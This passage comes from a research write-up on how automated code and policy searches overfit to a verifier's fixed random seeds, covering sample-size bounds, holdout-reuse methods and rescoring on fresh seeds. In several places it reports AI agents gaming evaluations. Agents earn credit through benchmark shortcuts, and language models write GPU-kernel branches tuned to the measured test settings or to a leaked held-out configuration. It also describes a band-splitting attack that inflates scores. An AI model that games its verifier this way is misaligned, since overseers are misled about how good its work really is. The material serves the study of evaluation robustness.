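In the 100-seed comparison, choosing the seed with the best validation loss instead of the median one lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, though the median reduction was only 0.003. Going from a simple linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. The reductions from choosing a seed measure only the luck that carried over to new data. Some luck can carry over because the team keeps the trained probe, including whatever it gained from its starting weights. AlphaEvolve's score, by contrast,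 is supposed to rate a design, and anyone who retrains that design with a new seed loses the old seed's luck.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) directly measures how far the scores of selected candidates fall when they are rescored, although the noise came from language models' sampling and not from a verifier's fixed seed. An evolutionary search combined small language models into pipelines that write code. It scored each pipeline once, on 25 problems, so a single lucky problem added four percentage points. When the researchers averaged five runs instead, scores on the main configurations fell by 5–7%. The best pipeline after this check did not come from the search run with the highest original score, so the noise had also affected the ranking. Scores do not always fall on fresh seeds, however. Metoyer found that they fell for the finalists of one search method but rose for those of another.

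### When the test cases stay fixed

Pelleriti and colleagues checked a larger set of searches for overfitting, but to test cases and not to a seed as such. They used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest tasks in which a program earns a score instead of a pass. Programs are scored on a public set of tests during a search, while the contest's organisers judge the final entries on a private set. The team took the programs that had set new public records in each run and rescored them on the private tests.

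The paper covers 30 combinations of a search and a problem, across four search frameworks. In nine of them, the public score rose between the starting program and the final one while the private score fell. Both scores rose in another nine, and the private score did not change in the remaining 12. According to the text, two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but according to the paper's counts, three did.

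Six of the nine losses were below 70 points on the contest's rating scale, and two of those were 3 points or fewer, which hardly counts as overfitting. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The framework ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on a problem where another framework, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. Three of the four frameworks lost points on another problem. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does, though 30 results are few for comparing ten problems and four frameworks.

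Their way of counting can also miss inflated scores. For example, a program that gained 1,000 points on the public tests and 100 on the private ones would count as a success because both scores rose, even though nine tenths of the apparent gain was specific to the public tests.

Whether a lower score on private test cases shows seed overfitting depends on where the cases come from. If a generator makes them from a seed, fixing the seed is the same as fixing the cases, and a new seed provides a fair retest. If people collected the cases by hand, the private ones may differ in kind from the public ones, and a program can do worse on them without having overfitted to the public ones.

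Eggensperger and colleagues give an example of each extreme. For one SAT solver on a uniform set of chessboard puzzles, the settings ranked almost identically on the training and test problems (correlation 0.99). For another solver on a mixed set of industrial problems, the correlation among the tuned settings was only 0.15. That second benchmark's designers had removed the hard problems from the training set and used them as the test set. Fresh seeds for the same generator avoid this mismatch because the old and new draws come from the same distribution.

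### How common is it?

Shao and colleagues provide the closest thing to a count, though it is an indirect one. They audited 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks, using a language model to decide whether an agent had found a shortcut and earned credit for it. In the audits with complete coverage, they found 352 runs with misleading scores. In 303 of these, the shortcut was an answer that was publicly available or already familiar. Only seven, or 2%, involved a predictable generator, a category that includes orderings and templates as well as seeds.

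That 2% is a share of the misleading runs, not of all runs, and for five of the benchmarks the auditors had picked out suspicious-looking runs in advance. They also rate predictable generators as the hardest kind of shortcut to detect, so they may have missed some. More importantly, their count would rarely include a search that overfits a seed through ordinary selection or tuning. On MLS-Bench, an agent may test its program on the named public seeds and adjust it to the visible scores. The auditors count this as legitimate unless they find evidence that the agent fitted the graded answers directly or used a shortcut.

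Agents also sometimes don't exploit an exposed seed. One task in AutoLab, another of the audited benchmarks, is to sort 50 million integers as fast as possible. The verifier generates the integers from a fixed seed and uses the same array in all five timed trials, so a program could save work from one trial and reuse it in the next. The agent instead wrote a genuine sorting routine. The audited runs used Claude Opus 4.8 by default, and Shao and colleagues warn that a stronger agent may find shortcuts that earlier agents did not use.

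These studies don't show how often fixed seeds cause overfitting, partly because of how the cases came to light. ByteDance's team were stress-testing their own tasks, Shao and colleagues built the bandit probe on purpose, and Kramár and colleagues offered an explanation for a curve that looked too good. People write up a score that falls from 301.5 to 12, but they have little reason to report a fixed seed that did no harm. Of these studies, only the Saps experiment repeated the same search with different numbers of fixed seeds and retested the results on new ones. It shows that a fixed seed can cause overfitting, and the agent cases show that the gap can be very large. Estimating how often this happens would require a sample of ordinary searches, chosen before anyone had looked at the results, and a fresh-seed score for every winner.

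## How many seeds must a verifier use before its scores can be optimised against?

In the Saps experiment, settings tuned on 10 or 100 seeds held up better on new seeds than settings tuned on one. Learning theory offers a way to work out how many seeds would be enough, because the verifier's seeds act as a training set to which the search fits its candidates. The number needed depends on how many different candidates the search could produce and how much information it gains about the seeds.

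### Rejecting every wrong candidate

Take a verifier that only passes or fails, and suppose that somebody lists K candidates before anyone draws the seeds. If a wrong candidate passes on one random seed with probability at most q, it passes on all of m independent seeds with probability at most q^m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. So the chance that any wrong candidate on the list survives is at most K × q^m. To keep this below δ, the verifier needs

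m ≥ ln(K/δ) / ln(1/q)

For the matrix check described earlier, q is one half. With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 27 seeds. With a trillion candidates it gives only 47, because each extra seed halves a wrong candidate's chance of passing. The union bound holds however the candidates' errors are related, even if the candidates all descend from one program.

A real search chooses its candidates as it goes, so nobody can list them beforehand. But we can count everything that it could possibly submit. There are 2^8,000 programs of 1,000 bytes, and for that many the formula gives about 8,007 seeds. The guarantee is also much stronger. With 99% probability, the draw of seeds leaves no wrong 1,000-byte program that passes them all. The search can then know every seed and still not cheat, because there is nothing for it to find. (This assumes that the program works only from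 its own code and the test input. If it can read a file of stored answers, the file counts towards its length.)

The number of seeds needed depends on q. For Freivalds' test, q is provably at most one half, but a test that runs a GPU kernel on random inputs has no such guarantee. If a kernel goes wrong on one random input in a hundred, q is 0.99, and the formula gives 1,833 seeds for a million candidates and about 552,000 to cover all possible 1,000-byte programs. A program can also be wrong on a single input out of billions, so no practical number of seeds will reject every wrong program. A benchmark can instead choose a failure rate, say 1%, and use enough seeds to reject every program that fails more often than that.

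Counting candidates sometimes greatly overestimates the number of test vectors needed. If the candidate C is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 32-bit entries, there are 2^32,000,000 possible candidates, so the formula gives about 32 million vectors. But 1,000 linearly independent vectors are enough. Only the zero matrix turns all of them into zero, so if C passes, the error matrix AB − C must be zero. With fewer than 1,000 known vectors, some wrong matrix will pass. However, multiplying A, B and C by 1,000 vectors takes as much work as three full matrix multiplications, while computing AB directly takes one. Freivalds' test therefore can't both save work and catch every wrong answer if the vectors are public.

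### Adleman's argument

Complexity theorists use the same reasoning to show that a fixed set of random numbers can serve for every input. The argument goes back to Leonard Adleman in 1978, and Bun (2023) sets out a later version in *Lecture Notes 16*. It starts with a randomised algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question about any n-bit input and is right at least two thirds of the time. Taking a majority vote over a number of runs proportional to n reduces the chance of error on any one input to 2^(−2n). There are 2^n inputs, so by the union bound, the chance that a random string of coin tosses gives a wrong answer on at least one of them is at most 2^n × 2^(−2n) = 2^(−n). This is less than one, so at least one string must give the right answer on every n-bit input, and a designer could build that string into the algorithm in place of the randomness.

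In a verifier, the candidate is the input and the string is the list of random draws. The calculation above for 1,000-byte programs uses the same argument with a less strict limit on the failure probability.

The proof also shows that almost every string works, but it gives no quick way to check a particular one. People have checked particular choices for a few problems, including primality testing. The Miller–Rabin test decides whether a number is prime by trying randomly chosen bases, and for any composite number, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it is composite. By the union bound, there must be a set of 16 bases that works for every composite number below 2^32. Mathematicians have found that just three bases, 2, 7 and 61, are enough. These bases are public, but nobody can use them to pass off a composite number in that range as prime.

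### Searches that learn from verdicts

If the seeds are hidden, the search gets information about them only through the verifier's replies, and far fewer than 8,007 seeds may be enough. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) count the possible sequences of replies instead of the possible programs. Once the solver seed is fixed, the earlier replies determine the next candidate, so the number of possible candidates in any round can't exceed the number of possible sequences of earlier replies.

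If a search gets one verdict per submission, covering all the seeds together, and stops at the first pass, every new submission follows an unbroken run of failures. The earlier verdicts are always the same, so the whole list of submissions could be fixed in advance. The verifier still needs only 27 seeds for a million attempts when q is one half.

A search for faster code usually continues after a pass, which increases the number of possible sequences of passes and failures. *SparseValidate*, one of the methods that Dwork and colleagues analyse, limits this number by setting a budget for the rarer reply. If a search makes a million submissions and stops after ten passes, it has about 2^178 possible candidates, and 185 seeds are enough. If any sequence of passes and failures is possible, there are so many sequences that the length of the program gives a better limit on the number of candidates.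 The number of seeds can be based on whichever count is smaller.

### Averaged scores

Estimating an average score takes many more seeds than reaching a pass/fail verdict, because a single failure is no longer enough to decide the result. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound for K candidates chosen before the seeds are drawn, with scores between 0 and 1. With N test cases (here, seeds), the chance that any measured score is more than ε away from the true score is at most 2K × exp(−2Nε²). For a million candidates, a tolerance of 0.1 and 99% confidence, this gives 956 seeds, compared with 27 for a verdict. A tolerance of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many.

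Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves a version for searches that learn from their scores:

r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of independently drawn test instances, in our case one per seed, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The total number of feedback bits, k, is the sum over all rounds of log₂ of the number of possible replies in each round. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate in the whole search has a measured score more than r above its true score.

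The proof turns the search into a fixed list of candidates. Fixing the solver seed settles the first candidate. If the verifier returns only "better" or "worse", there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones and so on. These form a tree that is fixed before anyone draws the verifier's seeds and contains every candidate the real search can reach. After ten rounds the tree has 1,023 candidates, and in general the tree and the starting candidate together have at most 2^(k+1). For any one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an excess of r to exp(−2Nr²/B²). The union bound multiplies this by 2^(k+1), and setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula. Gallego checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics line by line, taking Hoeffding's inequality as given.

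Gallego then applies it to a ten-round search at 95% confidence. With one comparison per round and three test instances, r comes to about 1.33B, which is wider than the entire range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Bringing r down to 0.1B takes about 530 instances. If the verifier instead returns three 64-bit numbers per round, it takes about 67,000. The same formula gives figures for replies in between:

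| Reply in each of ten rounds | Feedback bits | Instances needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 10 | about 530 |
| One score, rounded to a whole percentage | 67 | about 2,500 |
| One 64-bit score | 640 | about 22,400 |
| Three 64-bit scores | 1,920 | about 67,000 |

At this tolerance, each additional bit of feedback requires about 35 more seeds. The formula applies whether or not the search is designed to fit the seeds, and it treats every bit as information about the random draws alone. Most of the 64 bits in a real score probably don't help fit the seeds, so the last two rows are very conservative estimates.

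The figure of 67,000 is too low in one respect, though, because it is based on the feedback staying at 1,920 bits as the number of instances grows. The three numbers in Gallego's example are separate scores for the three instances. A verifier that kept reporting one score per instance would send 67,000 numbers a round, so the feedback would grow as fast as the test set, and r would stay at about 14.9B however many seeds the verifier used. Extra seeds therefore help only if the verifier combines their scores before replying.

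If the seeds are public, the number of replies no longer limits how much information the search can get about them, so we have to bound the error using the length of the program instead. Keeping the score of every 1,000-byte program within 0.1B of its true score takes about 277,000 seeds.

### An attack that comes close to the bound

Gallego also describes an attack that inflates scores at nearly the rate the bound allows, so a better proof could not reduce these numbers much for searches in general.

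Suppose each test input begins with a random number, and a program can compute which of 12 equally likely bands it falls in. The verifier has 48 seeds, so each band contains four on average, but some have more by chance. The attacker submits a program that scores σ above the normal program on inputs in band 1 and σ below it on inputs in band 2. If the submitted program's overall score is higher than the normal program's, band 1 has more seeds. Five more comparisons settle the other pairs. The final program does well on the more common band of each pair and badly on the rarer one. On fresh seeds the bands are equally likely, so the gains and losses cancel on average and the true score is unchanged.

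With b bands and N seeds, the attack takes b/2 comparisons and inflates the measured score by at least (σ/8) × √(b/N) on average. If σ is half the range of scores, this lower bound is about 3 points out of 100 in this example. The inflation in Gallego's simulations was about 14 points, which is about half the upper bound of 29 points for six bits of feedback and 48 seeds at 95% confidence.

Candidates can exploit the verifier only if they can recognise groups of test instances and treat them differently, a condition Gallego calls richness. Programs usually can, because they have to read their input. In Gallego's experiment with GPU kernels, language models wrote branches for particular test settings without any instruction to cheat.

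Drawing the tests from a huge range of values gives partial protection. If a program can name at most L specific values, and no value has a probability above μ, its average inflation is at most 2σL × √(μ/N). For a table of stored inputs, this limit soon becomes negligible as the range grows. But if a program groups the values into broad bands, like the 12 above, the size of the range makes little difference. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values and 50 bits of feedback, an attack that named individual values inflated the score only about 2% as much as one that grouped them.

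### Making the same seeds last longer

A large test set doesn't prevent overfitting if the replies reveal too much about the test data. Dwork and colleagues show this with an analyst who follows a common routine and isn't trying to cheat. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables of pure noise and a label chosen by coin toss. The analyst picked the variables most strongly correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the holdout data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the same holdout data, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random.

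Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, is easy to apply to seeds. The search practises on one set of seeds, and the verifier keeps a second set hidden. If a candidate's averages on the two sets differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the verifier returns the practice average, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden seeds. Otherwise, it returns the hidden average with some noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden seeds, provided that the search overfits only rarely. In the coin-toss experiment, the method kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy, though with looser settings than the proof requires.

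The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for competition leaderboards, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, a team can improve only about ten times, so most replies are repeats and carry little information. By their formula, a million submissions produce at most about 303 bits of feedback, compared with up to a million bits from unrestricted "better or worse" replies. About 10,700 seeds would keep the sampling error within 0.1 with 95% confidence, although the margin can add another 0.1 to the published score's error.

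A smaller margin makes the published score more precise but reveals more information. With the best margin, the worst-case error is roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of the number of test cases. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can improve on an inverse square root, even when the candidates are fixed in advance, and leave the gap between the two open. The guarantee assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

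### Fixing the scenarios on purpose

Some researchers have fixed the random draws to make a search easier. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first presented in 2000) describes a way to search for good policies, which are rules for choosing actions in a simulated world. The simulator takes its random numbers as input. Ng and Jordan draw m scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers, and score every policy on the same m scenarios. This removes the noise from the score, so the search can use any standard optimiser, including ones that follow the slope of the score uphill.

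Ng and Jordan's setup is a verifier with m fixed seeds, which the search can fit as closely as it likes. They ask how many scenarios will keep the measured score within ε of the true score for every policy at once. Because the search may consider infinitely many policies, they can't use the union bound directly, so they measure how varied the policies are. With two possible actions, the measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of situations for which the available policies can produce every combination of actions. The number of scenarios needed grows only polynomially with this dimension and with 1/ε, and it doesn't depend on how many states the world has or how complicated its rules are. The policy with the best measured score then has a true score within 2ε of the best available.

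With infinitely many possible actions, the guarantee can fail completely, even for policies that always take the same action. Ng and Jordan prove this with a simple game in which every action yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has a true score of zero. The simulator draws a number p between 0 and 1 and returns −1 if p lies in a set belonging to the chosen action, and +1 otherwise. Each set is a collection of intervals with rational endpoints and a total length of one half, and every such collection has a matching action. For any finite number of fixed scenarios, some collection avoids all of their values of p, so its action wins every time and gets a measured score of 1.

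The trouble comes from how the simulator turns random numbers into results, not from the game itself, which is simple. If the simulator made every action lose when p is at most one half, all the policies would get the same luck and no search could exploit it. Ng and Jordan prove that a polynomial number of scenarios is again enough if the rules linking states, actions and random numbers have limited variety and change smoothly.

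They also tested a milder version of the problem in a small maze with 65,536 possible policies, scoring all of them on each set of scenarios. When they scrambled the random numbers with a different function for each state and action, the chosen policies were only somewhat worse, as they had expected for such a small problem.

Many game verifiers have a similar weakness, because a candidate's actions can change which dungeon it gets. A search can add pointless steps until it gets an easy dungeon, and each attempt is another random draw. Giving each event its own random number, regardless of the candidate's earlier actions, would remove most of these extra draws.

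Relatively few scenarios may be enough if the simulator is well-behaved. Ng and Jordan used only 30 scenarios to train a controller with 30 adjustable weights to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. They repeated the search ten times and tested each controller on 50 new rides. None of the 500 rides was longer than about 1.07 km, while earlier work on the same simulator had reported rides of about 7 km. The only randomness was a small disturbance to the rider's balance, so different sets of disturbances were probably similar.

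In *Policy Search Using Paired Comparisons*, however, Strens and Moore (2002) reported an overfitting effect when they tested PEGASUS on two control problems, one of them a difficult chase between a pursuer and an evader. Their earlier paper, *Direct Policy Search Using Paired Statistical Tests* (2001), found that changing the scenarios during learning could produce policies that generalised better.

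### How cautious are the bounds?

The bounds can be far larger than the overfitting that ordinary searches produce. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle photo-rating competition in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test cases and reported scores to five decimal places. If we treat all the submissions as one search, Gallego's formula limits score inflation only to about 1.7 times the full range of scores. If the teams had fixed every submission in advance, the standard bound would be about 4% of the range. The competition showed little sign of overfitting. The leading submissions did slightly better on the 8,400 private cases than on the public ones, and the difference was within normal random variation.

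Blum and Hardt suggest that people may behave as if they were using the Ladder. Someone who checks the leaderboard only to see whether a new idea is clearly better ignores most of the information in the score. That seems plausible for people who make nine submissions each, but less so for an automated search that makes thousands and keeps every tiny gain. A small number of submissions doesn't guarantee protection either, because the attack with 12 bands needs only six comparisons.

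I would therefore read the formulas as a way to compare designs, not as a forecast.

Rounding a score to a whole percentage can help more than adding thousands of seeds. When r is larger than the range of scores, overfitting may still be slight, but the number of seeds doesn't guarantee that.

### When many seeds count as few

Every formula above assumes independent seeds. Suppose a verifier draws one maze and then 100 starting positions inside it. A candidate that happens to suit that maze will do well from most of the positions, so the 100 scores share a large piece of luck. If ρ is the correlation between scores that share a maze, N positions are worth only

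N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent draws. With ρ = 0.1, the 100 positions are worth about nine, and no number of positions in the same maze can be worth more than ten. A pass/fail test has the same problem. If a wrong program works on half of all mazes and always works from every position in those, it passes all 100 tests half the time.

Generating all of a verifier's tests from one short master seed creates a subtler problem. The guarantee for 1,000-byte programs needs 8,007 independent draws, which is more than a 1,000-byte program can store. But if the tests all come from the seed 42, a program can contain a copy of the generator and the number 42, recreate the whole list, and give correct answers only to inputs on it. Such a program might fit in a few hundred bytes, and it would pass however many tests the verifier generated. A verifier with public tests therefore has to draw its seeds separately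 from a true source of randomness and publish the full list.

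## What does re-running a solution under fresh seeds show, and what does it miss?

The bounds above limit how far a search could overfit. To learn how far a particular candidate did overfit, you can score it on seeds the search never used. This takes only a few extra runs and works even if nobody recorded the search.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the candidate, including its constants and the versions of the libraries it uses.
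2. Decide how many fresh seeds to use, then draw them.
3. Run the candidate and a baseline on the same fresh seeds.
4. Report the result of every run.
5. Do not use those results to choose between candidates.

The solution is frozen before the fresh seeds are run because any later change, even a bug fix, creates a new candidate that may have been influenced by the results on those seeds. Setting the number of seeds in advance stops people from adding runs until the average looks good. Metoyer also published the seeds for the reward search and its final tests before the search began, so nobody could pick convenient ones afterwards. That was safe because the search only adjusted twelve numbers and could not read the list. An AI agent that can open files might read it, so in that case it is better to draw the seeds after the freeze.

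A fresh score alone shows how good the candidate is, but not whether the search improved on the starting point. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore advise testing the default settings alongside the tuned ones. Hu and Tang similarly studied language models that rewrite their own instructions, scoring both the starting and the current instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about six points.

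How much precision the comparison gains from shared seeds depends on what the seeds control. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the simulated government learned, with or without a basic income, which would explain the high correlations in that study. The scores of two very different candidates may be much less correlated.

A report should include the score from every run, because an average can hide large differences between them. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms to make them learn better. On a task where a simulated robot arm picks up and places an object, one rewritten algorithm scored 965 on average, against 6.8 for the original. But its three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so Li and colleagues describe it as a solution that sometimes trains, not as a stable improvement.

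Choosing between candidates by their scores on the fresh seeds would bring back the winner's curse. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend that anyone who runs a tuner several times should use the training problems to pick the best result, and evaluate only that one on the test set.

### Rescoring the winners of two searches

Metoyer's reward search used two methods with equal budgets. CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser, drew each new group of ten candidates from around the best earlier ones, while random search drew all 120 of its candidates independently. A candidate's score was the agents' average success rate over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Metoyer then took the top three candidates from each method and trained new agents with them, using ten fresh seeds per task:

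| Search method | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

The falls fit a winner's curse, as Metoyer notes. The finalists had the highest of 120 noisy scores. Tuning to the seeds is an unlikely cause, because Metoyer changed the seeds with every generation, and CMA-ES proposed each candidate before it had any scores from the seeds used to evaluate that candidate. In later runs, the scores of the eventual CMA-ES winner had standard deviations of 0.06 on one task and 0.19 on the other, so an average over three runs of each has a standard error of about 0.06. If all 120 candidates had been that noisy and equally good, the best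 score would have been about 0.15 too high on average, compared with an average of 0.13 for the three falls.

The rises are harder to explain. The random-search finalists were also chosen as the top three of 120, so their search scores should have been too high as well. The excess may have been small, since most random candidates scored poorly and few came close to the finalists. But selecting high scores cannot, on average, make them rise on a re-run, so something else must have raised these scores.

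The changes may have been due to chance. The standard error of each is roughly 0.05, so only the rise of 0.108 is surprising. The two methods' finalists were also run on different sets of fresh seeds, so the random-search set may have been easy, or the CMA-ES set hard. Metoyer mentions the different sets and some noise from different processors as competing explanations, but tested neither. Running one reference reward on every set of seeds would have shown which sets were hard.

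The rescoring also reversed the ranking. Every random-search finalist now scored higher than every CMA-ES finalist, though the difference in seeds may explain part of that. Metoyer then picked the finalist with the best fresh score from each method, so these two scores had also been selected for being high, and tested both winners on the same 20 further seeds per task. The random-search winner fell from 0.632 to 0.58, while the CMA-ES winner stayed at about 0.59. This erased the random-search winner's lead of 0.037, and Metoyer found no clear difference between the two on these tasks.

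Li and colleagues repeated nine of their results because the search had saved only one score for each champion, the best algorithm it found for a task. The new scores were lower on seven tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and higher on the other two. They attribute the drops to having picked each champion as the best of many, and they report the new scores instead of the old ones, which is good practice. But nine tasks are weak evidence of this effect, known as the winner's curse, because if rises and drops were equally likely, seven or more scores would drop about 9% of the time.

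It is also unclear whether the repeats used new seeds. The study's standard protocol trains finalists on seeds 0, 42 and 123, and the repeats used the same three, except on one task with ten seeds. If the search had already used them, the changes in score came from something the seed does not control, such as the order of arithmetic on a GPU, and any luck tied to those seeds would have stayed in the new scores. Fresh seeds might then have shown larger falls.

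### Why a score falls

A score can fall on fresh seeds for at least four reasons, and each needs its own control:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed software or hardware | Rerun the candidate on the old seeds with the new set-up | The candidate no longer gets its old score |
| A harder set of seeds | Run a baseline on both the old and the fresh seeds | The baseline falls too |
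| A lucky score in the search | Rescore a random sample of late candidates | The winner falls, but the sample falls no more than the baseline |
| Dependence on particular draws | Rescore a random sample of late candidates | The sample falls more than the baseline |

Suppose a candidate scored 80 at the end of a search but scores 70 on fresh seeds. Re-run on the old seeds, it now scores 79, so the new set-up accounts for one point of the drop. A baseline scores 60 on the old seeds and 56 on the fresh ones, so harder seeds account for another four points, if they hurt both programs equally. The remaining five points come from overfitting to the old seeds during the search, apart from any noise left in the averages.

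The baseline has to be good enough that its score would differ between easy and hard seeds. On one of Metoyer's two training tasks, agents without any extra reward scored 0.003, and they would probably have scored close to zero on both. The baseline also must not have been chosen for its high score on the old seeds, because that score would then be subject to the winner's curse too.

It is harder to tell how much of the last five points is due to luck and how much to tuning. One approach is to predict the winner's curse from the noise and the number of candidates, then check whether the score falls by much more than that. Hu and Tang tried this on the changes that their loops accepted in the first generation, using 16 questions. The predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement averaged 9.1. But in one setting the prediction was 5.9 points and the result 1.9,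 and in another they were 7.0 and 12.9. Each of those settings had only four to six accepted changes, so a gap of a few points is not good evidence of tuning.

Re-running a random sample of candidates is a more direct test. If the winner was merely lucky, candidates that nobody picked for their scores should do as well on fresh seeds as on the old ones, on average. If the search has been fitting details to the old draws, later candidates inherit those details, so even a typical late candidate will lose points on fresh seeds.

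A change of hardware can look much like seed overfitting. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three puzzle solvers on Amazon's machines and again on a cluster in Freiburg. The solver that came first on Amazon's machines came second in Freiburg, and when they used the Amazon-tuned settings in Freiburg, that solver came last. In an earlier project, they found that writing the path to the same problem file in a longer form could change a program's running time by up to 20%, even though the program took the same number of steps.

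### Failures that new draws cannot reveal

Fresh seeds feed the same generator as the old ones, so they cannot reveal a weakness on inputs that the generator never produces. One of Metoyer's tasks requires an agent to find a key and open a door. Agents trained with the CMA-ES winner as their reward learned the task on all 20 new seeds. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that collected the reward without any progress on the task. On the same 20 seeds, only four agents learned the task, and the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The extra action had not existed during the search, so no number of fresh seeds for the original task would have exposed this weakness.

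Gallego counted such failures in searches for faster GPU kernels. The 65 completed searches used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round, a model proposed a kernel, and the verifier timed it on a few configurations (combinations of problem size and other settings). The kernel was kept only if it beat the current best. After each search, Gallego tested the final kernel once on a held-out configuration that changed the problem size, the mathematical parameters or the distribution of the data.

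In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the configurations that the search had measured. Sixteen of those 53 kernels (30%) failed on the held-out configuration, where they were wrong, slower than the starting kernel or at most 2% faster. An audit sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of the failure | Kernels | Example: speed relative to the starting kernel |
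|---|---|---|
| Special tuning for the measured configurations | 9 | 8.1 times when measured, 0.9 when held out |
| Wrong results in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 times when measured, wrong when held out |
| A strategy suited to the measured sizes or data | 3 | 6.9 times when measured, 1.02 when held out |
| Benign: no room for a speedup | 2 | 1.4 times when measured, 1.01 when held out |

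In the 8.1-times example, Opus wrote a fast path for polynomials of degree two, the only degree measured during the search. The held-out test used degree three, so it ran the neglected general code instead. Fresh seeds would have changed the random numbers but kept the degree at two, so re-running the solution would most likely have confirmed the speedup.

Another of the nine kernels contained no special case that a reviewer could spot. Its new subroutine was faster in the measured configurations, where each thread used it three times. In the held-out configuration, each thread used it fifteen times, which exhausted the chip's fast local storage and cut the speed to a third of the original.

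The kernel in the third row of the table sorts numbers into buckets. Gemini optimised it for numbers spread evenly across the buckets, but the held-out data was concentrated in a few of them. A new seed for the old generator would have produced evenly spread numbers again.

The two benign failures were real improvements. Both kernels did their calculations faster, but at the held-out size the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit. Without these two failures, the failure rate is 14 out of 53, or 26%.

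Some of the apparent successes were doubtful too. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four kernels that passed contained code written specially for it. Gallego repeated the searches for those tasks with and without the disclosure. For one task, GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.3 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration with the disclosure, but at 0.68 times without it.

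These rates are rough because Gallego used one type of chip and ran one search for each pairing of task and model. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. A language model graded the cases, and a second one, which hadn't seen the first one's grades, agreed on 15 of 21.

A failure on a held-out configuration is different from seed overfitting, and it does not always matter. Someone who only needs degree two can use Opus's kernel and get the full speedup. The kernel counts as a failure here because the task description specified one that works for any settings.

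### Should anyone tune a seed?

Gallego also repeated three of Opus's searches with new random sampling by the model. One again produced a kernel that ran at 0.89 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration, but it used a different shortcut. In another, the original speedup did not recur. Testing a finished kernel is therefore a separate experiment from testing the search that produced it, and this distinction resolves much of a disagreement about whether to tune random seeds.

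Bethard argues that the seed used to train a neural network is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, like the learning rate. In this view, researchers should try several seeds and keep the one that does best on validation data, or they will underestimate what their architecture can achieve. Eggensperger and colleagues, by contrast, treat tuning the seed as the extreme form of over-tuning.

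Bethard discusses seeds that are used only during training. Users receive the trained network, so they keep whatever the seed contributed, as with the Gemini probes. Eggensperger and colleagues instead study solvers that draw new random numbers each time somebody runs them with a new seed, so settings that suit one seed lose their advantage.

Suppose that networks trained with different seeds have a mean accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of two points. If a team trains 20 and can identify the best one, its accuracy will be about 83.7% on average. The team could then make any of three claims:

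- This network is 83.7% accurate. To check, keep the network as it is and test it on new data.
- The training method gives 80% with an arbitrary seed. To check, train new networks on fresh seeds and average their scores.
- The method gives 83.7% if you keep the best of 20 seeds. To check, repeat the whole process with new groups of 20, and count all 20 training runs in its cost.

All three claims can be true at once. In practice, the gain from choosing a seed will be smaller, because validation data are noisy and the team will sometimes pick the wrong network.

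Bethard similarly distinguishes comparing the best models that two architectures can produce from comparing the whole families of models. He wants researchers who compare families to vary every hyperparameter, because changing only the seed samples "a small biased slice of the family". The advice from Eggensperger and colleagues to test on many seeds is consistent with this, because they are testing one configuration, in which only the seed is left to vary.

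Researchers still disagree about misuse. A team can report the best of 20 seeds as if it were typical, and readers cannot tell unless they know how many seeds the team tried. Eggensperger and colleagues would rather nobody tuned seeds, while Bethard treats the number of seeds as part of the search budget. Publishing the number of seeds tried would address much of the concern.

Bethard's argument does not apply to verifier seeds, such as those in Metoyer's training runs. A reward function that works only with seed 1003 would be of little use to anyone else.

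## How many fresh seeds does it take to detect overfitting?

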